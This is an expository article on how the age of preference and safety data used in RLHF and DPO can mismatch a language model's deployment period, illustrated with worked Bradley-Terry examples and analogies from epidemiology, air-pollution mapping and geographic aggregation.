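# Temporal mismatch between preference data and deployment context in aligned models

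## How preference data is made, and which dates it carries

Temporal mismatch is the gap between when people recorded the judgements that shaped a language model's behaviour and when other people use the model. A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but not yet at answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests. A second stage, alignment, adjusts the model's behaviour toward what people want. It relies on preference data, which records that a person or a model judged one answer to a prompt better than another, and on safety data, the examples and judgements that teach a model what to refuse, allow or handle with care. The people who make these judgements are called annotators. Developers pay or invite them and give them written guidelines.

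Preference data is collected at a particular time, but the finished model stays in use for a year or more, and its deployment context (the time, users, rules, tools and tasks of its actual use) may have changed since then. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the result as "a static snapshot of preferences", because in both of the standard training methods the signal stops changing once collection ends. This follows from how the methods work, but few studies have directly measured how much harm an old snapshot does.

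### The life of one record

In an invented example, an office worker uses a chatbot on 9 November 2023 to write a short message to a manager, asking to work from home on Fridays. The developer keeps the prompt. On 5 February 2024, a newer model writes two answers to it. Answer A apologises for asking and offers to come in whenever needed, while answer B treats working from home as an ordinary request. On 14 February, an annotator reads both answers, consults the third version of the developer's guidelines, and picks A.

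*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT. Before that version existed, annotators had to write prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the answers came from models that had learned only from human-written demonstrations, and some came from later models that had already gone through preference training, so a single dataset held answers from different dates.

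Developers now often buy preference data from specialised vendors. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, then narrow the goals during the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team cannot easily postpone collection until its model is ready. Some of the judges are models, each with its own training date, though Lambert says their proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

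The developer trains a model partly on the invented record and releases the model in August 2024. On 1 December 2026, another office worker asks that model for the same kind of message.

| Event | Date | Months before 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user writes the prompt | 9 November 2023 | 37 |
| The developer finishes the model that will answer it | 18 December 2023 | 35 |
| The developer issues version 3 of the guidelines | 22 January 2024 | 34 |
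| The model produces answers A and B | 5 February 2024 | 34 |
| The annotator picks A | 14 February 2024 | 34 |
| The developer fits a reward model | 8 April 2024 | 32 |
| Training of the new model ends | 3 June 2024 | 30 |
| The developer releases it | 1 August 2024 | 28 |
| Another user asks for a similar message | 1 December 2026 | 0 |

The annotator's choice was five and a half months old when the model was released. It aged another 28 months while the model was in service, and faster work before the release would not have prevented that.

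Models can realistically stay in service that long. OpenAI plans to shut down a version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 on 14 January 2027, after 29 months, and a version of GPT-5 after 16 months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date of 20 April 2026 for a Claude Haiku 3 version dated 7 March 2024, after 25 months, though Claude Opus 4.1 lasted only 12. The preference judgements used to train each version must be older than the version itself. A preference record can also remain in use after the first model trained on it is retired. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that unstable preferences cast doubt on the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

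### From choices to scores

No annotator can judge every answer a model will ever give. The developer therefore fits a reward model, which learns from preference data to score answers as the annotators would. The usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the apologetic message scores 1.5 and the matter-of-fact one 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in a hundred should pick A. Equal scores give 50 in a hundred, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference counts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning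 from Human Preferences*, used the formula to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and lowers the average loss over the dataset. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

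The language model under training is called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty partly by the limits of the reward model, which is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Those answers came from a model of a certain date. The 18 December in the table therefore matters as well as the 14 February.

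### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to leave the reward model out. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same objective. For any reward r, the best policy has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Solving that for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

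The term Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. With w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair becomes

loss = −log σ( β log( π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ) )

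An answer's score now depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Before training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A, the apologetic message, by 4 and lowers that of the matter-of-fact one by 6, the difference in scores is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the predicted preference for A is again 73%.

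Each pair pushes the policy toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the push is stronger the more wrongly the policy currently orders the pair. This has an awkward consequence for old labels. When most of a dataset reflects a newer preference, a leftover label from before the change is exactly the kind of pair that the policy gets "wrong", so it pulls harder than a label that agrees with the rest. (That is a deduction from the formula; its size in practice is another matter.)

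DPO also suits reused data. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets than collect their own. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, their method trains a substitute for π_ref on the preferred answers. This reduces the mismatch between the old answers and the new policy, but the preference judgments still date from when they were collected.

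### No variable for time

Neither loss contains a date. Rafailov and colleagues write the dataset as a list of triples (prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer), and a triple from 2021 has the same form as one from 2026. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) add a time index to these formulas to give older labels less weight. They point out that without one, a change in preference appears as label noise, as though annotators had made random mistakes.

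Suppose that 80% of annotators in February 2024 would pick the apologetic message (A) over the alternative (B), that only 30% would in December 2026, and that a dataset holds equal numbers of choices from both months. The pooled share for A is 55%, so the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 in favour of A. The 2024 choices alone would give 1.39 in favour of A, and the 2026 choices 0.85 in favour of B. A reward model trained on the pooled data would therefore slightly favour the message that most December 2026 annotators reject. Nobody could tell from the pooled choices alone whether opinion had shifted or had stayed at 55% throughout.

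Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. A constant error rate suits lapses of attention, but it poorly represents changes of mind, which shift answers in one direction and affect some topics much more than others.

A dataset in which every label predates the change may be worse than a noisy one, because noise can at least make a developer suspicious. When all the labels are old, the choices agree with one another and the reward model fits them well. Its reward accuracy (the share of held-out pairs that it orders correctly) is also high, because the held-out pairs are just as old. The score difference stays at 1.39, and nothing in the data shows that the labels are out of date.

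Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the date of the comparison, the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator applied. They prove that, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the other answers across the mix of contexts in the data. Applied to dates, this means that each period counts in proportion to its number of comparisons, so a large old dataset affects the ranking more than a small recent one.

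### What can change around a label

An old preference label is misleading only if something it depended on has changed. The most obvious candidate is people's judgement. Preference drift is when the answers people prefer change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on a fixed set of a person's choices may fail to predict that person's later ones.

The same score may also reflect the judgments of different people. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. A reward model treats the judgments of such groups as if they came from one annotator. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well this carries over to other annotators by training reward models on four fifths of their contractors and testing them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the contractors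 left out, against 72.4% for those included. This result is fairly reassuring, but it compares people within a single project and doesn't test what happens as years pass.

The answers in preference data also become outdated. When a developer updates or replaces the policy, the answers to be scored change. This is called policy shift, and it can make a reward model unreliable even if people's preferences stay the same. Lambert therefore advises collecting judgements on answers from the current family of models, which in practice means collecting them repeatedly.

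The rules for labelling preference data can change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues report that the InstructGPT guidelines "evolved over the course of the project". OpenAI had annotators prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed the instructions correctly could therefore have chosen opposite answers to the same prompt at the two stages.

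Models may also be used in ways that nobody foresaw when the preference data was collected. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, but later dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how customers would use the text. Their prompts came from a page for trying out the model, not from finished products, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing. In February 2024, the annotator was judging a draft of the message to the manager, but by December 2026 the hypothetical chatbot may be part of an agent that sends the message by itself.

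### Why a knowledge cutoff is a different date

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for their models, but that date does not apply to everything a model has learned. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, meaning that the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable up to then. The page also gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and says the model will not be retired for a year after that, but it gives no date for human judgements. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions material from users and human trainers, but gives a single range for all its data, from about 2018 to the present.

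A single cutoff date is a rough guide even to a model's factual knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated cutoffs separately for different sources within the training text and found that they often differ drastically from the reported cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) locates the point at which a model's answers about events get worse, which for Grok-4 was late 2024 at the earliest. Tests like these rely on dated events and questions with checkable answers, which a taste for apologetic messages doesn't provide.

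A model's facts can be older or newer than the preferences it was trained on. The invented model's training text might end in September 2023, several months before the annotator made a choice. With a search tool, it could look up the employer's current rules on home working but still phrase the request in the way that pleased someone in February 2024. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses remote work as an example, noting that a model trained mainly on data from before the COVID pandemic could reinforce outdated assumptions about it. The paper adds that researchers have worked extensively on updating a model's facts, but much less on adapting a model to changed norms.

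A preference label can become wrong when a fact changes, even if nobody's taste does. For instance, an annotator may have preferred an answer because it named the right office-holder at the time. Correcting the fact in the model does not correct the label, which can still be used in the next round of training.

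## What out-of-date measurements do to an estimate

Epidemiologists often have to work with old measurements. In a cohort study, they measure healthy people at baseline, the start of the study, then wait ten or twenty years to see who falls ill. They record each person's blood pressure on a single morning, but the risk of stroke depends on blood pressure over many years. Preference labels have much the same problem, because one annotator's choice on 14 February 2024 is used to represent what users want for as long as the model stays in service.

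Statisticians have worked out which measurement errors weaken a finding and which can reverse it. The medical results below come from real patients and air monitors, and are only a partial analogy for preference data.

### Random error flattens the slope

"Exposure" is the general word for anything that may affect health, such as blood pressure, smoking or dirty air. Suppose that a person's true exposure is X and the recorded value is Z = X + error, where the error averages zero and has nothing to do with X. Statisticians call this classical error. A blood pressure cuff that reads a few points high one day and a few points low the next produces it. If the outcome rises with the true exposure along a straight line of slope β, then a line fitted to the recorded values has, on average, the slope

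λβ, where λ = var(X) / var(Z)

Here var is the variance, a measure of spread. The error makes Z more spread out than X, so λ is below 1 and the fitted line is too flat. If people's usual blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 9, λ is 144 / (144 + 81) = 0.64, and a study would estimate a slope only 64% as steep as the true one. The people with the highest readings include many whose blood pressure was higher than usual that day, and their risk is lower than you would expect from their readings. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* notes that the same weakening occurs in Poisson regression, the usual method for counts such as daily deaths.

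When records contain no individual measurements, researchers who study hazards at work often use a job-exposure matrix, which gives everyone in an occupation the same estimated exposure. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* treats this as Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the recorded one. Berkson error doesn't bias the slope in a simple linear regression, because if the matrix assigns welders ten units more than painters, welders really do get ten units more on average. But this holds only if the group averages are exact, and averages from the wrong decade usually aren't.

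### How a reading loses value over the years

Epidemiologists call the flattening regression dilution. Clarke, Shipley and colleagues (1999), in *Underestimation of risk associations due to regression dilution in long-term follow-up*, measured how it grows with time. They used readings repeated every two years for 30 years in Framingham, Massachusetts, and a second survey of London men 26 years after the first. In the first decade, baseline readings of blood pressure and cholesterol understated the association between risk and people's usual levels during that decade by about a third. The understatement grew to about a half in the second decade and two thirds in the third, so a researcher would have to multiply a third-decade estimate by about three to correct it.

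Part of this loss is unrelated to the age of the measurement. A blood pressure reading includes random variation from that day, which a second reading a week later would reveal, and the person's usual level also changes slowly over time. *Association of Blood Pressure With Cause-Specific Mortality in Mexican Adults* cites earlier findings that most of the long-term regression to the mean happens soon after the first measurement. Preference labels probably also contain both kinds of error, because annotators have lapses of attention and also change their minds over time, and only the error from changes of mind depends on the labels' age.

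To correct for dilution, researchers measure some of the participants again. They group people by their first reading and see how far apart the groups are at the second. If the top and bottom fifths were 50 points apart at the first reading and are 30 apart at the second, the ratio is 0.6, and a fitted slope of 0.3 becomes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. *Effects of Within-Person Variability in Spot Urinary Sodium Measurements* applies this kind of correction to the link between salt and blood pressure.

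No single ratio works for every trait. *How Follow-Up Period in Prospective Cohort Studies Affects Relationship Between Baseline Serum* (Grant and Boucher, 2024) cites Norwegian measurements from 1994 and 2008. The correlation between people's readings in those two years was 0.83 for body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), 0.47 for systolic blood pressure and 0.37 for cholesterol.

Newer readings do not always change an estimate much. *Atherosclerotic Risk Factors and Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Venous Thromboembolism* followed 5,970 Norwegians from 1994–95 and compared estimates based only on baseline readings with estimates that also used two later surveys. For heart attacks, updating blood pressure and blood fats made little difference. Updating smoking status, which had changed a good deal, raised the hazard ratio (the rate of heart attacks among smokers relative to non-smokers)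 from 1.80 to 2.08, though the margins of error overlap. A plausible reason that updating blood pressure had little effect is that a new reading is still a single noisy reading. Similarly, new preference labels from careless annotators could be little better than the old ones.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

Many exposures are recorded as categories, such as smoker and non-smoker, and putting someone in the wrong category is called misclassification. It is non-differential when the error rate does not depend on the outcome studied. If sick and healthy smokers are equally likely to be recorded as non-smokers, the two groups' smoking rates look closer than they are, and the association usually weakens. Beyea, Stellman and colleagues (2013), in *Imputation method for lifetime exposure assessment in air pollution epidemiologic studies*, warn of this problem when analysts use only recent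 exposures because older records are missing. People who have moved house end up in the wrong category, and real effects can disappear.

Differential misclassification is less predictable because the error rate differs between the groups being compared. It can strengthen an association, hide it or create a false one, and a careless choice of dates is enough to cause it. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes how cholesterol-lowering statins came to look protective against lung cancer. The researchers counted statin use only up to diagnosis for patients with cancer but set no such limit for people without cancer, who therefore had more time to become statin users. Counting statin use over equal periods in both groups removes the bias.

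### The period that matters

A measurement can also be accurate and recent and still come from the wrong period. An exposure window is the stretch of time in which an exposure affects the outcome, and the link between body weight and dementia shows how much depends on it. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiometabolic factors and risk of dementia in people with type 2 diabetes*, followed 249,958 adults in England, of whom 22,492 developed dementia. They compared people with a BMI of 30 or more with people below 25:

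| When the weight was measured | Dementia risk with a BMI of 30 or more |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 years before diagnosis | 32% lower |
| 5 to 10 years before | 15% higher |
| 10 years or more before | 43% higher |
| All periods together | 10% lower |

These figures come from different people, so part of the contrast may reflect who stayed in the study that long. But Kivimäki, Luukkonen and colleagues (2018), in *Body mass index and risk of dementia*, had already found the same reversal among 1.3 million people in 39 studies. For each five-point increase in BMI, the hazard ratio for dementia was 0.71 in the first ten years after measurement, 0.94 in the next ten and 1.16 after that. They attribute the reversal to weight loss. Dementia develops for many years before diagnosis, and people lose weight during that time, so a low weight shortly before diagnosis is often a result of the disease.

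The oldest measurement was the best one here for finding out whether obesity contributes to dementia, but the recent weight would be more useful for spotting patients who are already becoming ill. The overall figure of 10% lower is not useful for either purpose, because it mixes two opposite relations between weight and dementia in proportions that depend on how long the researchers followed people.

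Some methods make the choice of period explicit. Beyea and colleagues add up a lifetime of exposure as

Z = Σ E(t) · B(t)

where E(t) is the exposure in year t and B(t) is the weight given to that year. They try several forms of B: equal weights, heavier weights for childhood, weight only on the year of highest exposure, and weight only on the last few years. Wagner, Grodstein and colleagues (2021), in *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome*, develop a way to estimate such weights from the data, even when the measurements are noisy and some are missing. Training a reward model without dates amounts to using equal weights, which is an assumption about the exposure window even if nobody chose it deliberately.

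### Old maps that keep their order

Air pollution researchers deliberately use old data. A detailed pollution map of a city is expensive to make, so they often make one and apply it to addresses from ten or more years earlier or later. This works if the most polluted streets remain the most polluted, even as the air improves everywhere.

Cesaroni, Porta and colleagues (2012), in *Nitrogen dioxide levels estimated from land use regression models several years apart*, tested the practice in Rome. They measured nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic, at 67 places in 1995–96 and at 78 in 2007, including the original ones. At the places measured both times, the old and new measurements had a correlation of 0.79. The team then built a map from each campaign and used both maps to estimate the exposure of 684,000 adults at their home addresses. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.96, but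 this makes the old map look more reliable than it was, because both maps used the same traffic counts from 2005.

The maps also gave similar estimates for mortality across the typical range of exposure. For each additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre, mortality was 6% higher using the older map and 4% higher using the newer one. But the newer map showed larger differences between addresses. The middle half of the population spanned 7.2 micrograms on the older map and 10.4 on the newer one, and across that span both maps gave a 4% increase. Over the 12 years, the ranking of addresses had changed less than the size of the differences between them.

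Average pollution in Rome barely changed, so this was a mild test. In Montreal, the mean level of nitrogen dioxide fell from 20.1 to 11.3 parts per billion between 1985 and 2006. Even so, *Postmenopausal Breast Cancer Is Associated with Exposure to Traffic-Related Air Pollution* reports that 2006 readings at fixed stations correlated at 0.89 with those from 1996 and at 0.72 with those from 1985, though the 1985 correlation is very uncertain. *Methods for Assessing Long-Term Exposures to Outdoor Air Pollutants* concludes from studies in four places that the pattern of nitrogen dioxide often holds for up to ten years, with less certainty for other pollutants.

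Berríos Cintrón, Cáceres and Galán-Madruga (2026), in *Pollution NO2 and C6H6 Dynamics and their Implication for the Fitness-for-purpose*, examined two pollutants in the Madrid region. Between 2005 and 2022, nitrogen dioxide in urban areas fell by 35%, and its annual maps stayed similar, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. Benzene fell by 46%, but its map changed around 2010 and again around 2018. The first change may be partly due to an increase from 10 benzene stations to 14 at about the same time. The number of stations did not change in 2018.

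In *Association of Long-Term Near-Highway Exposure to Ultrafine Particles with Cardiovascular Diseases*, Li, Lane and colleagues (2017) had to assume that their Boston map stayed valid for 7 to 11 years, an assumption of the kind the Madrid study could check. They reasoned that other traffic pollutants had kept their pattern and that city transport changes slowly. That argument is sensible, but benzene also comes partly from traffic, so stability in some traffic pollutants may not extend to others. Similarly, evidence that people's taste for clear prose has held for ten years would be a poor guide to whether their taste for apologetic messages to managers has held too.

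Researchers can correct old measurements more easily when overall levels have changed than when the ranking of places has changed. *Association of Air Pollution Exposure with Incident Cataract Surgery*, a French study, starts from pollution maps for 2010 and rescales them year by year to cover 1990 to 2019. This works well if pollution fell by the same proportion across a region. A common scaling factor can't correct the maps if a new motorway has made a quiet street the most polluted in town.

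### Random flips in preference labels

Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that a fifth of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. The recorded share for A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share p into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The true gap is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, while the fitted one is log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, less than half as large. The reward model still ranks A first, because random flips move every share toward 50% but can't move it past 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong, which seems unlikely from inattention alone. With enough data, the reward model will therefore get the order right.

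However, the flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its gap, a 90% preference keeps 48%, and a 99% preference keeps only 29%. Even if annotators were unanimous, the fitted gap could not exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. An answer that nearly everyone finds unacceptable would therefore score only moderately below the alternative, which could be the more serious loss for safety data.

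### A change in one direction

Now suppose every label accurately records what the annotator wanted at the time, but opinion has since changed. When the old labels were collected, 30% of people preferred A, and today 90% do. If a share w of the labels is old, the pooled share for A is 0.9 − 0.6w.

| Old labels in the dataset | Pooled share for A | Fitted gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
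| 20% | 78% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 42% | −0.32 |
| All | 30% | −0.85 |

With 20% old labels, the damage looks just like random error; flipping 15% of fresh labels would also give 78%. Once old labels exceed two thirds, the reward model learns the wrong order. In general, the order reverses when the old share exceeds

(share now − 0.5) / (share now − share then)

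provided that the old majority was on the other side. If only 60% preferred A today and 30% did before, old labels would need to make up just a third of the data. Close questions are therefore the easiest to get wrong. If the earlier share had been 70%, by contrast, no quantity of old labels would put B ahead, as with the streets of Rome.

Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. For the share preferring A to rise from 30% to 90%, at least 60 of every 100 people must have switched from B to A. If nobody switched the other way, the old labels are wrong for two thirds of the people who now prefer A and for none of those who now prefer B. These errors don't cancel out, so buying more labels of the same age makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

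### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Regression dilution concerns errors in the input to a regression, such as blood pressure. A reward model's inputs are the prompt and the answers, which the dataset records exactly. The error is in the outcome, which is the recorded choice. In a straight-line regression, purely random error in the outcome would make the slope less certain but wouldn't bias it. Random error still shrinks preference gaps, because a choice has only two values and random flips pull the share of choices for each answer toward one half. The two worked examples follow from the Bradley-Terry formula and don't depend on the medical findings, but the ratios Clarke and colleagues found for blood pressure can't be applied to reward scores.

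Blood pressure also has a usual level that a single reading misses and several readings can approach, but a person who has changed their mind has no such level. Averaging people's judgements from 2024 and 2026 might produce a preference that nobody held at either date. A developer also cannot calculate a correction from a dataset in which each pair was judged once. They would need a new sample of judgements on the old pairs, equivalent to a resurvey in a blood pressure study.

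The largest difference is in how the estimate is used. When an epidemiologist reports a slope that is too flat, readers underestimate a risk, whereas a developer trains a policy to score highly on the estimate. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy under the RLHF objective would favour A over B with odds of exp(gap / β), where gap is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

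With β at 0.1, the policy writes A practically every time whether the gap is the true 2.20 or the diluted 1.05, so for this pair the random flips that halved the estimate have almost no effect on behaviour. If all gaps shrank by the same factor, the developer could undo the shrinkage entirely by lowering β. But with 80% old labels the gap is −0.32, and the low β magnifies this reversed preference. The policy writes A only 4% of the time, although 90% of people now prefer it and even among the pooled labels, 42% favour it.

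Random errors also cause problems when there are many answers to choose from. Suppose each of 100 answers has a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero for an answer picked at random, but about 1.8 for the answer with the highest score, the same as that answer's average true quality. This happens because choosing the highest score favors answers that the reward model overrates. A regression doesn't select its data in this way.

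In that example the chosen answer is at least much better than average, but with a systematic error it might not be. A reward model fitted to labels from February 2024 might have learned that apologies raise the score. The policy could then produce a message with five apologies, more than any annotator saw or would have wanted even at the time. The penalty in the objective limits how far the policy shifts toward a learned preference, but it is the same whether that preference is current or out of date.

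## Pooling people, places and periods into one preference

The examples so far have treated each month's annotators as a single group, with one share favouring each answer. A real dataset mixes people from several countries, hired at different times to judge different kinds of prompt, and the developer fits one set of scores to all their judgments. Geographers have studied this kind of mixing since the 1930s, because census offices publish averages for districts while researchers usually want to know about individuals. Most of their findings apply to preference data only by analogy.

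### From points to areas

The support of a measurement is the unit of place, time or group to which it refers. A rain gauge measures rainfall at one spot, whereas a county's rainfall figure refers to thousands of square kilometres. If Z(s) is the quantity at point s, its average over an area A is

Z(A) = (1 / |A|) ∫_A Z(s) ds

The integral adds up the values at every point in A, and dividing by the area's size, |A|, turns the total into an average. Change of support means drawing conclusions about one kind of unit from data measured on another. Estimating an average from point values is fairly easy if the points are numerous and well spread, but recovering the point values from an average is much harder, because many different patterns of rain produce the same county average.

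Bradley, Wikle and Holan (2015), in *Regionalization of Multiscale Spatial Processes using a Criterion for Spatial Aggregation Error*, illustrate this with household incomes in the United States. Virginia and New York both look moderately well off on their map of states, but their map of counties shows high incomes only around Richmond and Manhattan.

A preference label has a tiny support: one person judging one pair of answers on one afternoon. The developer wants to know about all the model's users for as long as it stays in service. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled preference for one answer over another as

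p̄ = (1/n) · (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

where Pᵢ is the probability that annotator i prefers the first answer. This is the areal average with people in place of points. In an actual dataset, though, someone who judged 2,000 pairs usually counts twenty times as much as someone who judged 100, and the "area" is whoever the vendor employed.

Fuentes and Patterson (2026), in *From Kriging to Spatial AI*, distinguish the scale at which people record data from the scale at which they make decisions, and warn that a finer map isn't necessarily more relevant to the decision. Similarly, buying more labels from the same annotators gives a more precise estimate of those annotators' preferences, which may still differ from the users' preferences.

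### Boundaries that change the answer

Statistics about areas depend on where the boundaries are, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into a scale effect, from using larger or smaller units, and a zoning effect, from drawing different boundaries around a similar number of units.

His example is Washington, D.C., where 69% of residents in the 2000 census were non-white. Averaging the percentages for the city's 188 census tracts gave 72%, but averaging those for its 27 zip codes gave 56%. A likely reason is that a plain average gives a nearly empty zip code as much weight as a crowded one. The correlation between the numbers of white and elderly residents also changed, from 0.28 across 433 small block groups to 0.32 across the tracts.

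In the best-known experiment, Openshaw and Taylor (1979) compared the Republican share of the vote with the share of older residents in the 99 counties of Iowa and found a correlation of 0.35. They then merged the counties into between 6 and 72 regions, in many different ways, and recalculated the correlation each time. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* notes that the results clustered at or near the original value. A typical set of boundaries therefore changed the correlation little, but an analyst with only one map can't tell whether its boundaries are typical. *S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018) reports that the results varied more when the regions were fewer and larger.

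Merging data changes averages less than it changes most other statistics. When Duque and colleagues simulated up to 900 areas and merged them at random, the mean almost never changed detectably, but the variance changed much more, especially when neighbouring areas were unlike each other. If this carries over to preference data, pooling could preserve the overall share for an answer while hiding how much people disagree about it.

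Real preference data provides some evidence of this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgements of crowdworkers and experts, mainly on 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two pools often disagreed about individual pairs, but combining the judgements into a ranking of so few models hid this. Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with expertise, because two experts judging the same pair also disagreed half the time.

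### Why group figures mislead about individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring what holds for individuals from what holds for groups. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson showed how large the error can be by using the 1930 US census to calculate the same correlations for people, states and the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions.

| Unit | Correlation between being Black and being illiterate | Correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate |
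|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| 48 states | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| 9 divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

In the first column, grouping greatly exaggerates a real association. In the second, it reverses one. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. (Later researchers found an error in Robinson's state data and corrected −0.53 to −0.46, which doesn't affect the point.)

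Robinson explained that group data contain only totals. If you know how many immigrants and how many illiterate people a state had, you still don't know how many of the immigrants were illiterate.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) describes how the segregationist George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with more Black residents in the 1968 presidential election, but worse in such counties in South Carolina. His extra support in North Carolina came from white voters who lived near more Black people. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Someone who saw only the North Carolina county figures might wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him.

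A reward model can be misread in the same way. If 60% of labels favour an answer, every annotator might mildly prefer it, or 60% might strongly prefer it while 40% strongly dislike it. Comparing a model's answers with national surveys leaves the same ambiguity, because survey results are also averages.

### Joining data recorded on different scales

Statisticians can combine mismatched data if they model what all the measurements have in common. Pan and Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Spatially-Temporally Misaligned Data Using Predictive Stacking*, studied how ozone affects asthma in California. About 200 monitoring stations supplied monthly ozone averages at single points, but the state published emergency visits for asthma only by county and year.

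Their model assumes that an unobserved ozone level, Z, exists at every place and moment. This is the latent process. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

station reading = average of Z at that point over the month + error

asthma rate = other factors + β · (average of Z over the county and year) + error

The method also assumes a rule for how similar ozone levels are at nearby places and times. Analysts use this rule and the station readings to estimate a range of plausible values for Z everywhere, including where there are no stations. They average those values over a county and a year to get an exposure with the same support as the asthma rate, then estimate β, the effect of ozone. Uncertainty about the ozone level carries through to the estimate of β, so a county with few monitors isn't treated as being as well measured as one with many.

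Zheng, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian INLA-SPDE Approach to Spatio-Temporal Point-Grid Fusion*, use the same idea to map soil moisture in a Scottish river catchment. They combine ground sensors with satellite data, treating each satellite value as an average over a grid cell instead of a reading at its centre. They give the two sources separate error terms because soil probes and satellites have different kinds of error.

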